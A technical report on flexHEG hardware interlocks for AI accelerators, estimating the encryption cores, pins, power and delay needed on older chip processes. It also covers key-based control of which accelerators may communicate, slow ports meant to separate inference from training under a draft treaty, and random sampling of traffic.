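*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of flexHEG that places a secure processor between the accelerator and everything outside it. The accelerator, its memory and the processor would share a tamper-proof enclosure, and the processor could read, block or encrypt any data entering or leaving the enclosure. In the 2025 version, the traffic can instead pass through a buffer that the processor reads directly.

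Petrie and Aarne want the interlock on the data path because the verifier can then treat the accelerator as a black box. This placement also makes it easier to adapt the design to a new chip without learning the manufacturer's secrets. The traffic also shows how accelerators work together. A single accelerator in a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications, but the data moving between accelerators shows much more of the whole computation.

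Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to use the data and programs that accelerators exchange to check that a cluster ran only its declared workload. The interlock must also be able to read the data. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts the H100's PCIe traffic, so an interlock on that link would need the keys. A prover could also encrypt data in software before it leaves the accelerator, so the agreement would have to forbid this or require the prover to share those keys too.

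Petrie and Aarne consider several positions for the interlock, which differ greatly in how well they suit an old manufacturing process.

| Position | Traffic it could handle | Difficulty for a mature-node chip |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die | memory and all links | has to use the accelerator's own leading-edge process |
| Chiplet beside the die | memory or links | can use another process, but space is tight and data rates are very high |
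| Inside the HBM | memory reads and writes | current base dies already use newer processes |
| NIC | scale-out network | a separate, replaceable part with a lower data rate |
| Network relay or switch | traffic between accelerators | a switch combines the traffic of many accelerators |

Baker and colleagues describe a similar choice for network taps, devices that intercept the traffic on a link. A tap at the server's edge has to handle about 100 GB/s, compared with about 1 TB/s at the chip, but less of the work is visible from there.

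The size of the enclosure determines which links need encryption. HBM is in the same package as the accelerator, so an enclosure around the package protects the memory wires. An enclosure around a rack of 72 accelerators would also protect NVLink, so only the network would need encryption. Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to develop, but anyone who opens one, whether to attack it or to make a repair, gains access to many accelerators.

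Meta's Llama 3 training run, which Petrie and Aarne cite, had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. If the interruptions were spread evenly, each group of 72 H100s would have one every 26 days, although many would not require anyone to open the rack. An interlock at the rack's edge would also miss traffic between accelerators inside the rack.

### The NIC as a place for trusted logic

Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC a promising place to retrofit an interlock. It is on the main route between servers, its design is typically simpler than a CPU's, and it can read HBM directly. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 already contains programmable processors and encryption circuits that work at up to 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s).

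Amazon's Nitro system uses NICs as a security boundary between virtual machines. Amazon also fits its own NICs in its NVL72 systems, which shows that the NICs in those systems can be replaced. However, large cloud companies have their own protocols and hardware for managing and encrypting their networks. Petrie and Aarne think the companies could probably replace these protocols and hardware with a flexHEG version, but at considerable cost.

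A NIC covers only the scale-out network. If each H100 had its own enclosure, an interlock would also have to cover NVLink and PCIe, which together carry 1,028 GB/s. An interlock in a switch would have to handle more traffic. Even at the H100's NVLink rate, each of nine switches serving a rack of 72 accelerators would carry 7.2 TB/s. Some switches also process the data passing through them, for example by adding up results from several accelerators. They would have to decrypt the data first, so the verifier would have to trust them too.

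### How AES-GCM works

AES-GCM is a standard method that keeps data secret and reveals any changes to it. It uses AES, which encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. Each block goes through 10 rounds for a 128-bit key or 14 for a 256-bit key. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called an S-box, rearranges and mixes the bytes, and combines the result with part of the key. The last round skips the mixing.

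GCM, or Galois/Counter Mode, turns this into a way to protect whole messages:

1. The sender chooses a nonce, a number that it never uses again with the same key.
2. For each block of the message, AES encrypts the nonce together with a counter. The result is 16 bytes of key stream.
3. The sender combines the key stream with the data using XOR, an operation that flips a data bit wherever the key stream has a 1.
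4. A function called GHASH reduces the encrypted blocks to a short value, from which the sender calculates a tag of up to 16 bytes.
5. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if it does not match. Applying XOR with the same key stream recovers the data.

For encrypted blocks X₁ to Xₙ, and leaving out a final block that records the message's length, GHASH calculates:

X₁ × Hⁿ + X₂ × Hⁿ⁻¹ + … + Xₙ × H

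H is a secret value made by encrypting a block of zeros. Multiplication is defined so that every result fits in 128 bits, and addition is XOR.

The encryption half is easy to run in parallel because each counter value is independent of the others. GHASH is harder, since a simple circuit needs the result for one block before it can start on the next. *Efficient and High-Performance Parallel Hardware Architectures for the AES-GCM* (Mozaffari-Kermani and Reyhani-Masoleh, 2012) divides GHASH between eight multipliers by using higher powers of H. Each multiplier handles every eighth block, and combining the results takes three more cycles, so a message of n blocks takes n/8 + 3 cycles instead of n.

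An interlock must not reuse a nonce with the same key, because a repeated nonce could expose both the data and the secret that protects the tags. If the interlock uses a packet number as the nonce for each 4,096-byte packet at 100 GB/s, a 32-bit number repeats after 176 seconds and a 64-bit number after about 24,000 years. The interlock must also keep the number through a power cut or start again with a new key.

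### The estimate for an H100

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt its own traffic. They allow about 50 operations per byte for AES with a 256-bit key, based on 14 rounds of four operations each, and add half as much again for authentication. The total is 75 operations per byte. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

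This gives about 3 per cent for NVLink at 900 GB/s, 11 per cent for HBM at 3 TB/s, and 0.5 per cent for PCIe at 128 GB/s. The PCIe line mistakenly repeats the HBM rate of 3,000 × 10⁹ bytes per second, but the printed result is correct for 128 GB/s.

Petrie and Aarne present these as order-of-magnitude figures. The H100 reaches its peak throughput only on matrix multiplication, while AES consists mainly of table look-ups and byte shuffling. Encryption in ordinary accelerator software would therefore probably take a much larger share. Petrie and Aarne recommend dedicated encryption circuits, which can also leak less information through timing and power draw.

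### Counting the cores on a slow chip

An AES core that accepts one 16-byte block per cycle at 200 MHz handles 3.2 GB/s. Dividing each link's data rate by 3.2 gives the number of cores:

| Link | Cores for the H100 generation | Cores for Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| NIC, one direction | 32 | 71 |
| PCIe, both directions | 40 | no rate listed |
| NVLink, both directions | 282 | 938 |
| HBM, reads and writes | 938 | 6,000 |

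Each core needs its own authentication circuit that also accepts one block per cycle. An interlock that encrypts outgoing network traffic and decrypts incoming traffic needs twice the number for the NIC, or 63 cores for the H100 generation.

The reference module's bus is so narrow that even one such core would be idle at least three-quarters of the time. Smaller cores are slower. *An Energy-Efficient Reconfigurable DTLS Cryptographic Engine for Securing Internet-of-Things Applications* (2019) describes one that takes 11 cycles per block, so at 200 MHz it would handle 291 MB/s. A 100 GB/s NIC would need 344 of them.

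### Published encryption cores

One block per cycle is realistic even at 180 nm. *A High Speed Architecture for Galois/Counter Mode of Operation (GCM)* (Yang, Mishra and Karri, 2005) reports 34 Gb/s at 271 MHz, which is almost exactly one block per cycle. *High-speed hardware architectures for authenticated encryption mode GCM* reports 42.7 Gb/s for a similar design at 130 nm. *High-Speed Parallel Hardware Architecture for Galois Counter Mode* (Satoh, 2007) describes a design with four parallel paths, also at 130 nm. The smaller of two versions reaches 102 Gb/s, which implies a clock of about 199 MHz if each path takes a block per cycle. Satoh found that speed grows almost in proportion to the amount of hardware.

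At 65 nm, Mozaffari-Kermani and Reyhani-Masoleh's fastest design has eight AES engines running at 689 MHz. It would handle about 88 GB/s on long messages, or 81 GB/s on 4,096-byte packets if each packet must finish before the next starts. Helion, which sells ready-made circuit designs, offers a slower core for the same node. At 28 nm, CAST sells a very small core that takes about 44 cycles per block. *Tessera* (2026), which proposes encrypting the model weights that small AI devices read from memory, estimates the size of a much faster 28 nm encryption circuit.

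Chip designers often measure size in gates, where one gate is the area of a simple two-input logic circuit. The last column gives the number of copies needed for one direction of a 100 GB/s NIC.

| Design | Node | Throughput | Size | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessera, encryption only | 28 nm | 22.4 GB/s | 100,000 gates, 0.04 mm² | 5 |
| CAST | 28 nm | 0.26 GB/s | 11,378 gates | 393 |
| Mozaffari-Kermani and Reyhani-Masoleh | 65 nm | 88 GB/s | 1.70 mm² | 2 |
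| Helion | 65 nm | over 4 GB/s | about 225,000 gates | 25 |
| Satoh, smaller version | 130 nm | 12.8 GB/s | 600,000 gates | 8 |
| Satoh, faster version | 130 nm | 20.3 GB/s | 979,000 gates | 5 |
| *High-speed hardware architectures for authenticated encryption mode GCM* | 130 nm | 5.3 GB/s | 297,000 gates | 19 |
| Yang and colleagues | 180 nm | 4.3 GB/s | not stated | 24 |

These figures do not come from finished chips. *Tessera* projects its numbers from other designs, Helion's are targets, and CAST's come from software that converts a design into gates before anyone lays out the wiring. Mozaffari-Kermani and Reyhani-Masoleh's results also leave out wiring, and their engines use 128-bit keys. A 256-bit key needs 14 rounds instead of 10, so the AES part of a fully pipelined design would grow by about 40 per cent.

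Even so, most of the complete designs need a similar total number of gates to handle a 100 GB/s NIC. CAST, Helion and all three 130 nm versions each need between 4.5 and 5.6 million gates, counting all the copies required to reach that speed. Mozaffari-Kermani and Reyhani-Masoleh's design needs only about 1.6 million.

Five million gates would occupy about 2 mm² at 28 nm and 10 mm² at 65 nm, based on the gate sizes in *Tessera* and in Mozaffari-Kermani and Reyhani-Masoleh's study. If area grows with the square of the nominal node size, they would need about 42 mm² at 130 nm and 80 mm² at 180 nm. Any of these would fit on one chip. Handling the H100's NVLink traffic would take nine times the area, or about 370 mm² at 130 nm. Handling its HBM traffic would take 30 times, or about 1,250 mm², which exceeds the roughly 850 mm² limit for a single chip made with normal printing methods (uncited).

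The power required is also manageable. *Tessera* assumes 0.5 picojoules per bit at 28 nm, so encrypting the NIC's 100 GB/s would take 0.4 watts and encrypting NVLink traffic would take 3.6 watts. *An IoT Endpoint System-on-Chip for Secure and Energy-Efficient Near-Sensor Analytics* (2016) cites a 65 nm AES circuit that encrypts up to 620 Gb/s per watt. At that efficiency, encryption would take 1.3 watts for the NIC, 12 watts for NVLink and 39 watts for HBM. Authentication would add to these figures. The 65 nm circuit is also a low-power design, and a faster one might be less efficient.

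A modern process mainly reduces the number of AES cores needed. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes an AES core, designed by an AI agent, that exceeds 400 Gb/s at 3.2 GHz in a 7 nm design kit. Two of these could encrypt one direction of a 100 GB/s NIC, which would take 32 of the 200 MHz cores. Using 32 cores is still feasible, and because they are identical, an inspector can compare them with one another.

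### Getting the data through the pins

Traffic enters an interlock on one side and leaves on the other, so the chip needs two full sets of fast connections. A 100 GB/s NIC carries 800 Gb/s each way, and the H100's NVLink carries 3,600 Gb/s each way. If each SerDes lane has one transmitter and one receiver, the number of lanes on each side is the link's one-way rate divided by the one-way rate of one lane.

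Laboratory circuits give an idea of the link speeds each process can reach. Yang (2018) built 65 nm transmitters that run at 8 to 16 Gb/s, but these were designed for low power, and others have built faster ones at that node. *Design Techniques for High-Speed Wireline Transmitters* (Razavi, 2021) describes reaching 80 Gb/s at 45 nm. The uncited rates in the table are rough guides to published research.

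| Process | Speed per lane | Lanes per side, 100 GB/s NIC | Lanes per side, H100 NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm CMOS | 64 to 200 Gb/s (uncited) | 13 to 4 | 57 to 18 |
| 45 nm CMOS | 80 Gb/s (Razavi) | 10 | 45 |
| 65 nm CMOS | 16 Gb/s (Yang) | 50 | 225 |
| 130 to 180 nm CMOS | about 3 to 10 Gb/s (uncited) | 267 to 80 | 1,200 to 360 |
| 130 nm silicon-germanium | about 100 Gb/s (uncited) | 8 | 36 |

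Each lane typically uses four pins, two in each direction. An interlock for the NIC built in 65 nm CMOS, the ordinary process for digital chips, would therefore need 400 data pins for both sides. One for NVLink would need 1,800, plus many more for power and ground.

The interlock must also match the signalling speed of the devices at each end, and adding lanes does not help with this. The H100's PCIe connection has 16 lanes at 32 Gb/s, and its NVLink uses lanes of 100 Gb/s (both uncited). A chip limited to 16 Gb/s per lane cannot read either signal. PCIe devices can agree on a slower speed, so a 65 nm interlock could run the connection at 16 Gb/s per lane. This would halve the connection's bandwidth from 64 to about 32 GB/s each way, including for any network traffic the accelerator sends over PCIe.

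A separate converter chip could split each fast lane into several slow ones. A converter on the outer side of the interlock would handle only encrypted data. If tampered with, it could delay or corrupt packets, but the receiver would detect any changes from the tag. A converter on the accelerator's side would handle readable data and could send a copy elsewhere, so it would have to be inside the enclosure, and the verifier would have to inspect it as carefully as the interlock.

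The converters could be made in silicon-germanium processes, which add very fast bipolar transistors to ordinary 130 nm CMOS and so reach modern lane speeds with large features. But fewer foundries offer these processes, and the fast circuits use a lot of power. The circuits are also largely analogue, as SerDes circuits are in any process, so inspectors would have to check component values and electrical behaviour as well as confirm that the right logic gates are present.

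The connections can use more energy than the encryption. A 200 Gb/s transmitter at 28 nm takes roughly 5 picojoules per bit (uncited), ten times *Tessera*'s figure for AES. With 800 Gb/s leaving on each side, the transmitters alone would use about 8 watts.

### How much delay the interlock adds

Thirty-two cores can keep up with a 100 GB/s NIC but still delay every packet. If the interlock gives each incoming packet to a single free core, that core needs 256 cycles to process the 256 blocks in a 4,096-byte packet, or 1.28 microseconds at 200 MHz. The packet takes only 41 nanoseconds to arrive. The interlock also has to store about 131 kB for the 32 packets in progress. If the receiving interlock works the same way, the total delay is 2.56 microseconds.

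Splitting each packet across all the cores is much faster. With Mozaffari-Kermani and Reyhani-Masoleh's method extended to 32 multipliers, a packet would take 8 cycles, plus 5 to combine the results, for a total of 65 nanoseconds. However, the chip would be more complicated, because its internal data path would have to deliver 500 bytes to the cores every cycle.

Petrie and Aarne describe reducing the delay further by preparing the AES key stream before the data arrives, so that the sender only has to XOR the two and can send the tag afterwards. Design & Reuse's *Secure-IC's Securyzr(TM) AES-GCM Ultra-Low Latency* lists a commercial circuit whose vendor claims that encryption adds no clock cycles. The receiver must still either hold each packet until it has checked the tag, or pass the data on immediately and raise an alarm if the tag is wrong. With immediate delivery, an accelerator may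 already have used false data by the time the alarm is raised.

Converting the signals on each side of the chip adds further delay, probably tens of nanoseconds (uncited). Nobody seems to have published a measured delay for a complete interlock, so the effect on a real training run is unknown. It is probably greatest on NVLink, where accelerators often wait for one another's results.

The tags take up some of the link's bandwidth. A 16-byte tag adds 0.4 per cent to a 4,096-byte packet but 6 per cent to a 256-byte one, well above Petrie and Aarne's rough threshold of 1 to 2 per cent. One tag could cover several small packets, but the receiver would have to wait longer to check it.

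### Faster links with every generation

The interlock also has to keep up with future accelerators. NVLink bandwidth grew by about 35 per cent a year from the H100 to Rubin. If that continued, an interlock that took three years to design and install would need about 2.5 times the bandwidth of the links that existed when work began.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that integrating flexHEG into all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. According to the Epoch AI analysis they cite, older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A separate interlock could be ready sooner, but its makers would have to produce a new version whenever the link speed changed.

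More encryption cores can handle some of this growth. Faster lanes are harder to support, because a new accelerator may use a signalling speed that the old process cannot reach. The parties could agree to cap link speeds at what the interlock supports. This would preserve the inspectable design, but it would slow developers' training, and the slowdown would grow with each generation.

### Reading a buffer instead

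Petrie and Aarne suggest an easier version in which the interlock only reads the traffic from a buffer and does not encrypt it. Fast hardware, such as a NIC, would receive and forward the packets while the interlock examined copies. The interlock would add no delay and would not have to match the link's signalling speed. They say the interlock would ideally have direct access to a buffer and direct control over the encryption hardware, without its makers having to build the rest of the data path.

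The reference module could copy only 0.8 per cent of a 100 GB/s stream, or one packet in 125. If it froze a 128 MB buffer, it would need 160 milliseconds to read data that arrived in 1.28 milliseconds. It could instead read the first 32 bytes of every packet, which would use about 98 per cent of its bus. Those bytes might be enough to record the source, destination and length, but the module would have no time left to analyse them.

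A larger module with 32 simple processors running at 200 MHz would have about 262 cycles in total for each packet, enough to look up a permitted destination and check a sequence number. It could also hash a short header, but it could not search the other 4,000 bytes for signs of a prohibited workload.

The verifier has to trust the hardware that fills the buffer, because a compromised NIC could omit packets or show the module harmless ones. The module examines a packet while the NIC is forwarding it, so it can raise an alarm or stop later traffic but may be too late to block that packet. If the module randomly chooses which packets to copy, the NIC is less likely to hide a large amount of traffic, as long as the NIC cannot predict the choice or control what the module receives. If the module controls the keys, it can decide which devices may communicate, and it does not have to handle their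 data.

### Which links each node could serve

Encrypting HBM traffic would take too many encryption circuits to be feasible at the older nodes, and encrypting NVLink traffic would take enough to be expensive. For the network and PCIe, the limit is usually pin speed. These judgements assume a purpose-built chip, because the reference module could handle little more than 1 Gb/s Ethernet.

| Node | Fastest realistic link | What prevents it from going faster |
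|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 100 GB/s NIC, or the H100's PCIe | NVLink needs dozens of very fast lanes on each side |
| 65 nm | PCIe at about 32 GB/s each way | current networks and NVLink use faster lanes |
| 130 nm and 180 nm CMOS | 10 Gb/s Ethernet | slow lanes, although the encryption circuits could do more |
| 130 nm silicon-germanium | possibly a 100 GB/s NIC, with separate chips for encryption | power, inspection of analogue circuits, few suppliers |

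An H100 NVLink interlock is physically possible at 28 nm. Its encryption circuits would occupy roughly 20 mm², and the chip would need 36 lanes of 100 Gb/s on each side. But it would resemble a high-end network switch more than a small trusted module, and Rubin's links would already be too fast for it. A separate module could not intercept HBM traffic at any process node.

The best case for a mature-node interlock is therefore a 28 nm NIC, with an enclosure large enough to contain NVLink. However, 28 nm was the hardest node to inspect in Dorschel and colleagues' study.

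## Controlling links through keys and permissions

A verification module can determine which accelerators may communicate by controlling their 32-byte encryption keys, while the fast circuits in their NICs do the encryption. The module's workload then depends on how many accelerators communicate and how often their keys change, not on how much data they exchange.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

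Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol in which a module at each accelerator handles the keys while a fast cipher engine encrypts the traffic. The protocol uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key but only the matching private key can decrypt it.

1. The operator declares a network graph, which lists the accelerators that will send data and the recipients of each.
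2. Each module reads the graph and lists the devices to which its own accelerator will send data.
3. The module asks an outside governance system for permission. If the system agrees, it returns an approval certificate and the recipients' public keys. The approval can include limits on time or bandwidth.
4. The module generates a random session key and loads it into the cipher engine on its outgoing link.
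5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends out the results.
6. Each recipient's module decrypts the session key. It can also check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipient's module loads the key into the cipher engine on its incoming link, which can now decrypt the sender's data.

In a decentralised version, the module looks up public keys in a local table instead of asking for permission. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring device manufacture could publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare the tables. The lookup shows which devices are genuine, but nobody approves the cluster. With a governance system, the verifier learns about every cluster before the cluster starts work and can refuse it, although a fault in the system could delay lawful jobs.

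Encrypting a session key with a public key doesn't prove who sent it, so the modules would also need to sign their messages. Each sender could sign one statement for all its peers, containing a hash of the session key and the job number. The job number stops an attacker from replaying an old message. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) similarly requires accelerators that hold protected model weights to authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host server. These accelerators can also prove which firmware they are running. A module could require the same proof from a cipher engine before giving it a key.

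Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. The same key both encrypts and decrypts, so an attacker who compromises one recipient can read everything its senders transmit and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their past transmissions, which would expose forgeries. At 100 GB/s, fast hardware would have to compute those hashes, and the module would only sign the result.

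### The cost of exchanging keys

If a module running at 200 MHz does 100 public-key operations per second, it has 2 million cycles for each. This rate is a conservative assumption for a chip with suitable circuits, since an elliptic-curve operation takes about 420,000 cycles on OpenTitan. At this rate, a module with 64 peers would take 0.64 seconds to encrypt its session key for all of them and another 0.64 seconds to decrypt the 64 keys it receives.

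In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators where each communicates directly with all the others, a module needs about 100 seconds to send its key and another 100 seconds to decrypt the keys it receives. Checking the senders' signatures could take 100 seconds more. The modules work in parallel, so the whole cluster is ready after about five minutes.

The connection to the module can be as slow as the arithmetic. A session key encrypted with ML-KEM, the main post-quantum standard for this purpose, is about 1.1 kB (uncited). Sending 10,000 encrypted keys takes 14 milliseconds over the reference module's bus but 87 seconds over the management bus.

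An operator can avoid much of this work by leaving unnecessary connections out of the graph. Petrie and Aarne note that a central service would also reduce public-key encryption. For example, each module could send its session key to the service and receive all the others in one encrypted package. For 10,000 accelerators the package is 320 kB, which a compact AES core can decrypt in about a millisecond. But the service would hold every key and could read all the traffic, so the developer would have to trust it.

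### How often keys must change

A module needs a new session key for each job, when an approval expires, and after a power cut if it has lost track of the nonces it has used. When an accelerator leaves the cluster, every accelerator that sent data to it needs a new key, because the departing accelerator still has the old keys.

Heavy traffic uses up keys much faster. One AES-GCM key should protect only a limited amount of data, even with 64-bit packet numbers, which never run out in practice. TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic, recommends a limit of about 24 million 16 kB records per key (uncited), or 390 GB. A 100 GB/s NIC sends that much in four seconds.

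The sender and recipients can change keys this often without public-key encryption by each hashing the current key to produce the next one. If each update takes four SHA-256 blocks, a module that receives data from 10,000 senders needs 13 milliseconds to update all their keys. However, a device that has left the cluster can do the same calculation, so excluding it requires a fresh random key.

Modules can also replace keys quickly after the first exchange. If each pair of modules keeps a shared secret, they can use it to send each other new session keys encrypted with AES. Even at 1,000 cycles per peer, this takes 50 milliseconds for 10,000 peers. A full public-key exchange every hour would occupy about 8 per cent of the module's time. The accelerators could keep working with the old keys until the new ones were ready.

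### Fixed sets, caps and time limits

The simplest rule that keys can enforce is that a fixed set of accelerators may communicate only with one another. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which the manufacturer assembles the set as a pod and each chip accepts connections only from the others in it. How to replace a broken chip securely is an open question. If keys determine membership, a trusted authority can approve a replacement and the other modules can send it their keys. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a cap on the number of chips each chip may communicate with, which only the trusted authority can change.

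Capping each accelerator's peers does not by itself limit the size of a cluster, because accelerators can relay data. If each has 64 peers, data can reach up to 4,032 more accelerators at the second step and about 254,000 more at the third. The authority therefore has to examine the whole graph of links. Under a simpler rule, the module could hold keys for only one approved group at a time and require the accelerator to clear its memory before joining another.

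Keys also work without monitoring the network's layout, because an unapproved accelerator can't read encrypted traffic no matter where someone plugs it in. Monitoring the layout is difficult. O'Gara and colleagues point out that NICs and switches receive information only about the devices connected directly to them. Cluster-management software covers more of the network, but operators might be able to tamper with it cheaply.

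Permissions can also control traffic within a single accelerator. In *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022), a hardware unit intercepts traffic between cores and uses a table to let only cores on the same job communicate. A separate engine uses keys from that table to encrypt data leaving the accelerator. A slow module could fill in such a table, since the fast hardware does the checking.

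To enforce a time limit, the modules at both ends delete the session key when the approval expires. This resembles a licence for computation but covers only the connection, so the accelerators can still compute alone with whatever is in their memory. A cipher engine that secretly keeps an old key cannot exchange data with an honest engine that has deleted its copy.

### A software limit or a slow port

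An approval can also limit how fast two accelerators exchange data, and the NIC could enforce that limit. The module would send the NIC a signed setting with the permitted rate and an expiry time. The NIC would then keep an allowance of bytes that grows at the permitted rate and shrinks with every packet, and it would delay packets whenever the allowance runs out. The setting takes a few hundred bytes, and the authority could change it within seconds.

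However, the hardware could still run at full speed, so the limit is only as reliable as the NIC. The module can compare the bytes one NIC reports sending with the bytes its peers report receiving, but a prover who has altered every NIC's firmware can make the reports agree.

A physically slow port removes this dependence. At 1 Gb/s, moving a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours, whatever the firmware does. The port is also slow enough for the reference module to sit in the path as an interlock. With traffic at full speed in both directions, each byte crosses the module's bus twice, which uses 500 of its 800 MB/s. A compact AES core that handles 291 MB/s can encrypt and decrypt the 250 MB/s of combined traffic. The verifier then doesn't have to trust any faster hardware on that link.

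*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that could use such ports. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations but allows existing models to keep running. Article VII lets the treaty's technical body restrict bandwidth and latency between chips, or between chips and the data-centre network, to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. According to the commentary, low-bandwidth cables would effectively limit chips to inference.

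### How slow the port has to be

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 what bandwidth limit would separate training from inference. They consider pods of 128 H100s with fast links inside and one slow link to the outside, and take their figures from Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives about 810 GB of gradients, the numbers that determine how the model changes, every 6.2 seconds, which requires 131 GB/s in each direction. For inference, a pod takes in about 40,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second at 17 bits each, or 85 kB/s. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

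A prover could narrow the gap with methods designed for slow connections. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100. If the two savings multiply, training would need only 13.1 MB/s.

| Port speed | Time to move 1 TB | Reference module cycles per byte | Bandwidth compared with the 13.1 MB/s estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 1,600 | 0.01 times |
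| 100 Mb/s | 22 hours | 16 | 0.95 times |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 1.6 | 9.5 times |
| 25 Gb/s | 5.3 minutes | 0.06 | 240 times |
| 400 Gb/s | 20 seconds | 0.004 | 3,800 times |

By this estimate, a 1 Gb/s port is too fast because, although it would slow ordinary training about a thousandfold, it could carry nine times the traffic needed by training methods that communicate less. Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 Mb/s, which would slow even those methods about 100 times but still leave room for text, since text compresses well. Their estimate combines results from separate experiments, mostly on much smaller models, and the limit would have to be lower if training methods improved.

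The 25 Gb/s row matters because the draft treaty counts chips as a networked cluster if the total bandwidth between servers exceeds that figure. It also counts chips on slower connections if they are networked to perform workloads together, but inspectors can't tell that from a cable's speed.

The draft mentions latency as well as bandwidth because high latency and low bandwidth obstruct different ways of dividing up a training run. Scher and Thiergart explain that latency matters less when each pod trains a full copy of the model, because the pods communicate only about twice per step. Splitting the model's layers between pods needs less bandwidth but is more sensitive to latency. A slow port makes latency easy to add, since holding all traffic for 100 milliseconds takes a 12.5 kB buffer at 1 Mb/s, compared with 10 GB for a 100 GB/s NIC.

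Loading a model is harder, since Llama 3.1 would take 75 days at 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch between 1 Mb/s and about 400 Gb/s, with the fast setting available perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could exchange gradients during the fast periods, but they would have to train for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, and the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500. A 1 Gb/s incoming port controlled by the module would be safer. Loading the model would take 1.8 hours, or 4 per cent of the time if done every 48 hours, and outgoing traffic could stay at 1 Mb/s.

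Bandwidth limits do not restrict every activity. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in two years, so a pod of 128 could do it in three months without any outside connection. The verifier would need smaller pods or another check on what happens inside them. If developers spent most of their computing power on generating training data, much of that work could also continue, because it is inference. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a limit suited to text may block images and video.

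### Relying on a fast cipher engine

Where accelerators need fast links between pods, the verifier has to rely on a cipher engine that the module can't fully monitor. A compromised engine could leak its key, keep using the key after it expires, send data unencrypted, or accept data from an unapproved sender.

The module can check a sample of the encrypted packets. It needs copies from a network tap outside the engine, because a compromised engine could supply false ones. The module has the key and the expected packet number, so it can recalculate each sampled packet's tag and check that it matches. The compact AES core takes about 14 microseconds to process a 4,096-byte packet, so the module could check at most 0.3 per cent of the packets leaving a 100 GB/s NIC. To test how the engine handles incoming traffic, the module can send packets encrypted with the wrong key and check that the engine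 rejects them, although a compromised engine might detect the tests.

Sampling packets cannot reveal a leaked key. An encryption engine could encrypt every packet correctly and still leak the key by slightly delaying some of them. At one bit per packet, a 256-bit key would take 256 packets, which a 100 GB/s NIC sends in about 10 microseconds. An unapproved accelerator could then read the traffic and forge messages, and every sampled packet would still pass the check.

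Inspecting the engine is a stronger check. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to build confidence in the module, and these could also apply to a cipher engine. The parties could publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They could use FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Tampering may be easier to spot in FPGAs because their structure is regular. The parties could also buy parts from several manufacturers and compare their outputs.

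Two rival states could also each supply an engine, and the two engines would encrypt the traffic in turn with different keys. The prover's engine would come first, so the verifier's engine would handle only encrypted data. If the prover's engine leaked its key, an outsider would still need the verifier's key to read the traffic. This would double the encryption circuits and add delay, but neither state would have to trust the other's engine to protect its interests.

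Encryption also has to cover every route out of the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues note that a prover could avoid a restricted chip-to-chip link by sending data over PCIe to the CPU and on to other accelerators. They suggest increasing PCIe latency to discourage this. A few compromised devices could also bridge supposedly separate clusters by carrying only the averaged gradients, which would take much less effort than compromising every accelerator.

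Controlling the physical connections reduces the need to trust the engine. If a sealed pod keeps its fast links inside and every outside cable passes through a slow module, a compromised engine has no fast route to another pod. Inspectors would have to confirm that there are no hidden cables or transmitters. Scher and Thiergart compare 500 Mb/s with the speed of a 5G phone. That speed is almost five times the bandwidth in their estimate for economical training, so they suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a conductive shield that blocks radio signals.

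## Checking a random sample of traffic and computation

A module that recalculates the tags on 0.3 per cent of a cipher engine's packets is sampling at random, and it can sample other fast data paths the same way. If it checks one packet in 1,000 from a 100 GB/s NIC, it processes 100 MB/s, an eighth of what the reference module's bus can carry. The packet rate falls from 24 million to about 24,000 per second, so the module has some 8,200 clock cycles for each packet instead of eight. But the verifier has to accept that the module will miss some violations.

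### Real tags and dummy tags

Petrie and Aarne propose a sampling protocol for an interlock that is too slow to encrypt everything passing through it. The interlock puts genuine authentication tags on a few blocks of data, chosen so that an attacker who alters traffic between two accelerators can't tell which blocks have them. A block here means the data that one tag covers, such as a 4,096-byte packet, not the 16-byte unit of AES.

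1. When two interlocks open a channel, the sender uses public-key encryption to give the receiver a symmetric key and a secret random seed.
2. Both sides use the seed to generate the same series of numbers between 0 and 2N. Each number is how many blocks to skip before the next genuine tag, so the sender tags about one block in N.
3. The sender attaches something that looks like a tag to every other block as well, but these are dummies.
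4. The receiver picks some of the genuine tags at random and checks only those.

The last step reduces the receiver's work. It also keeps an attacker from using an extra flexHEG device that receives the same data to test reliably whether an altered block will pass. Each receiver makes its own selection, so a block that passes at one device may still fail at another.

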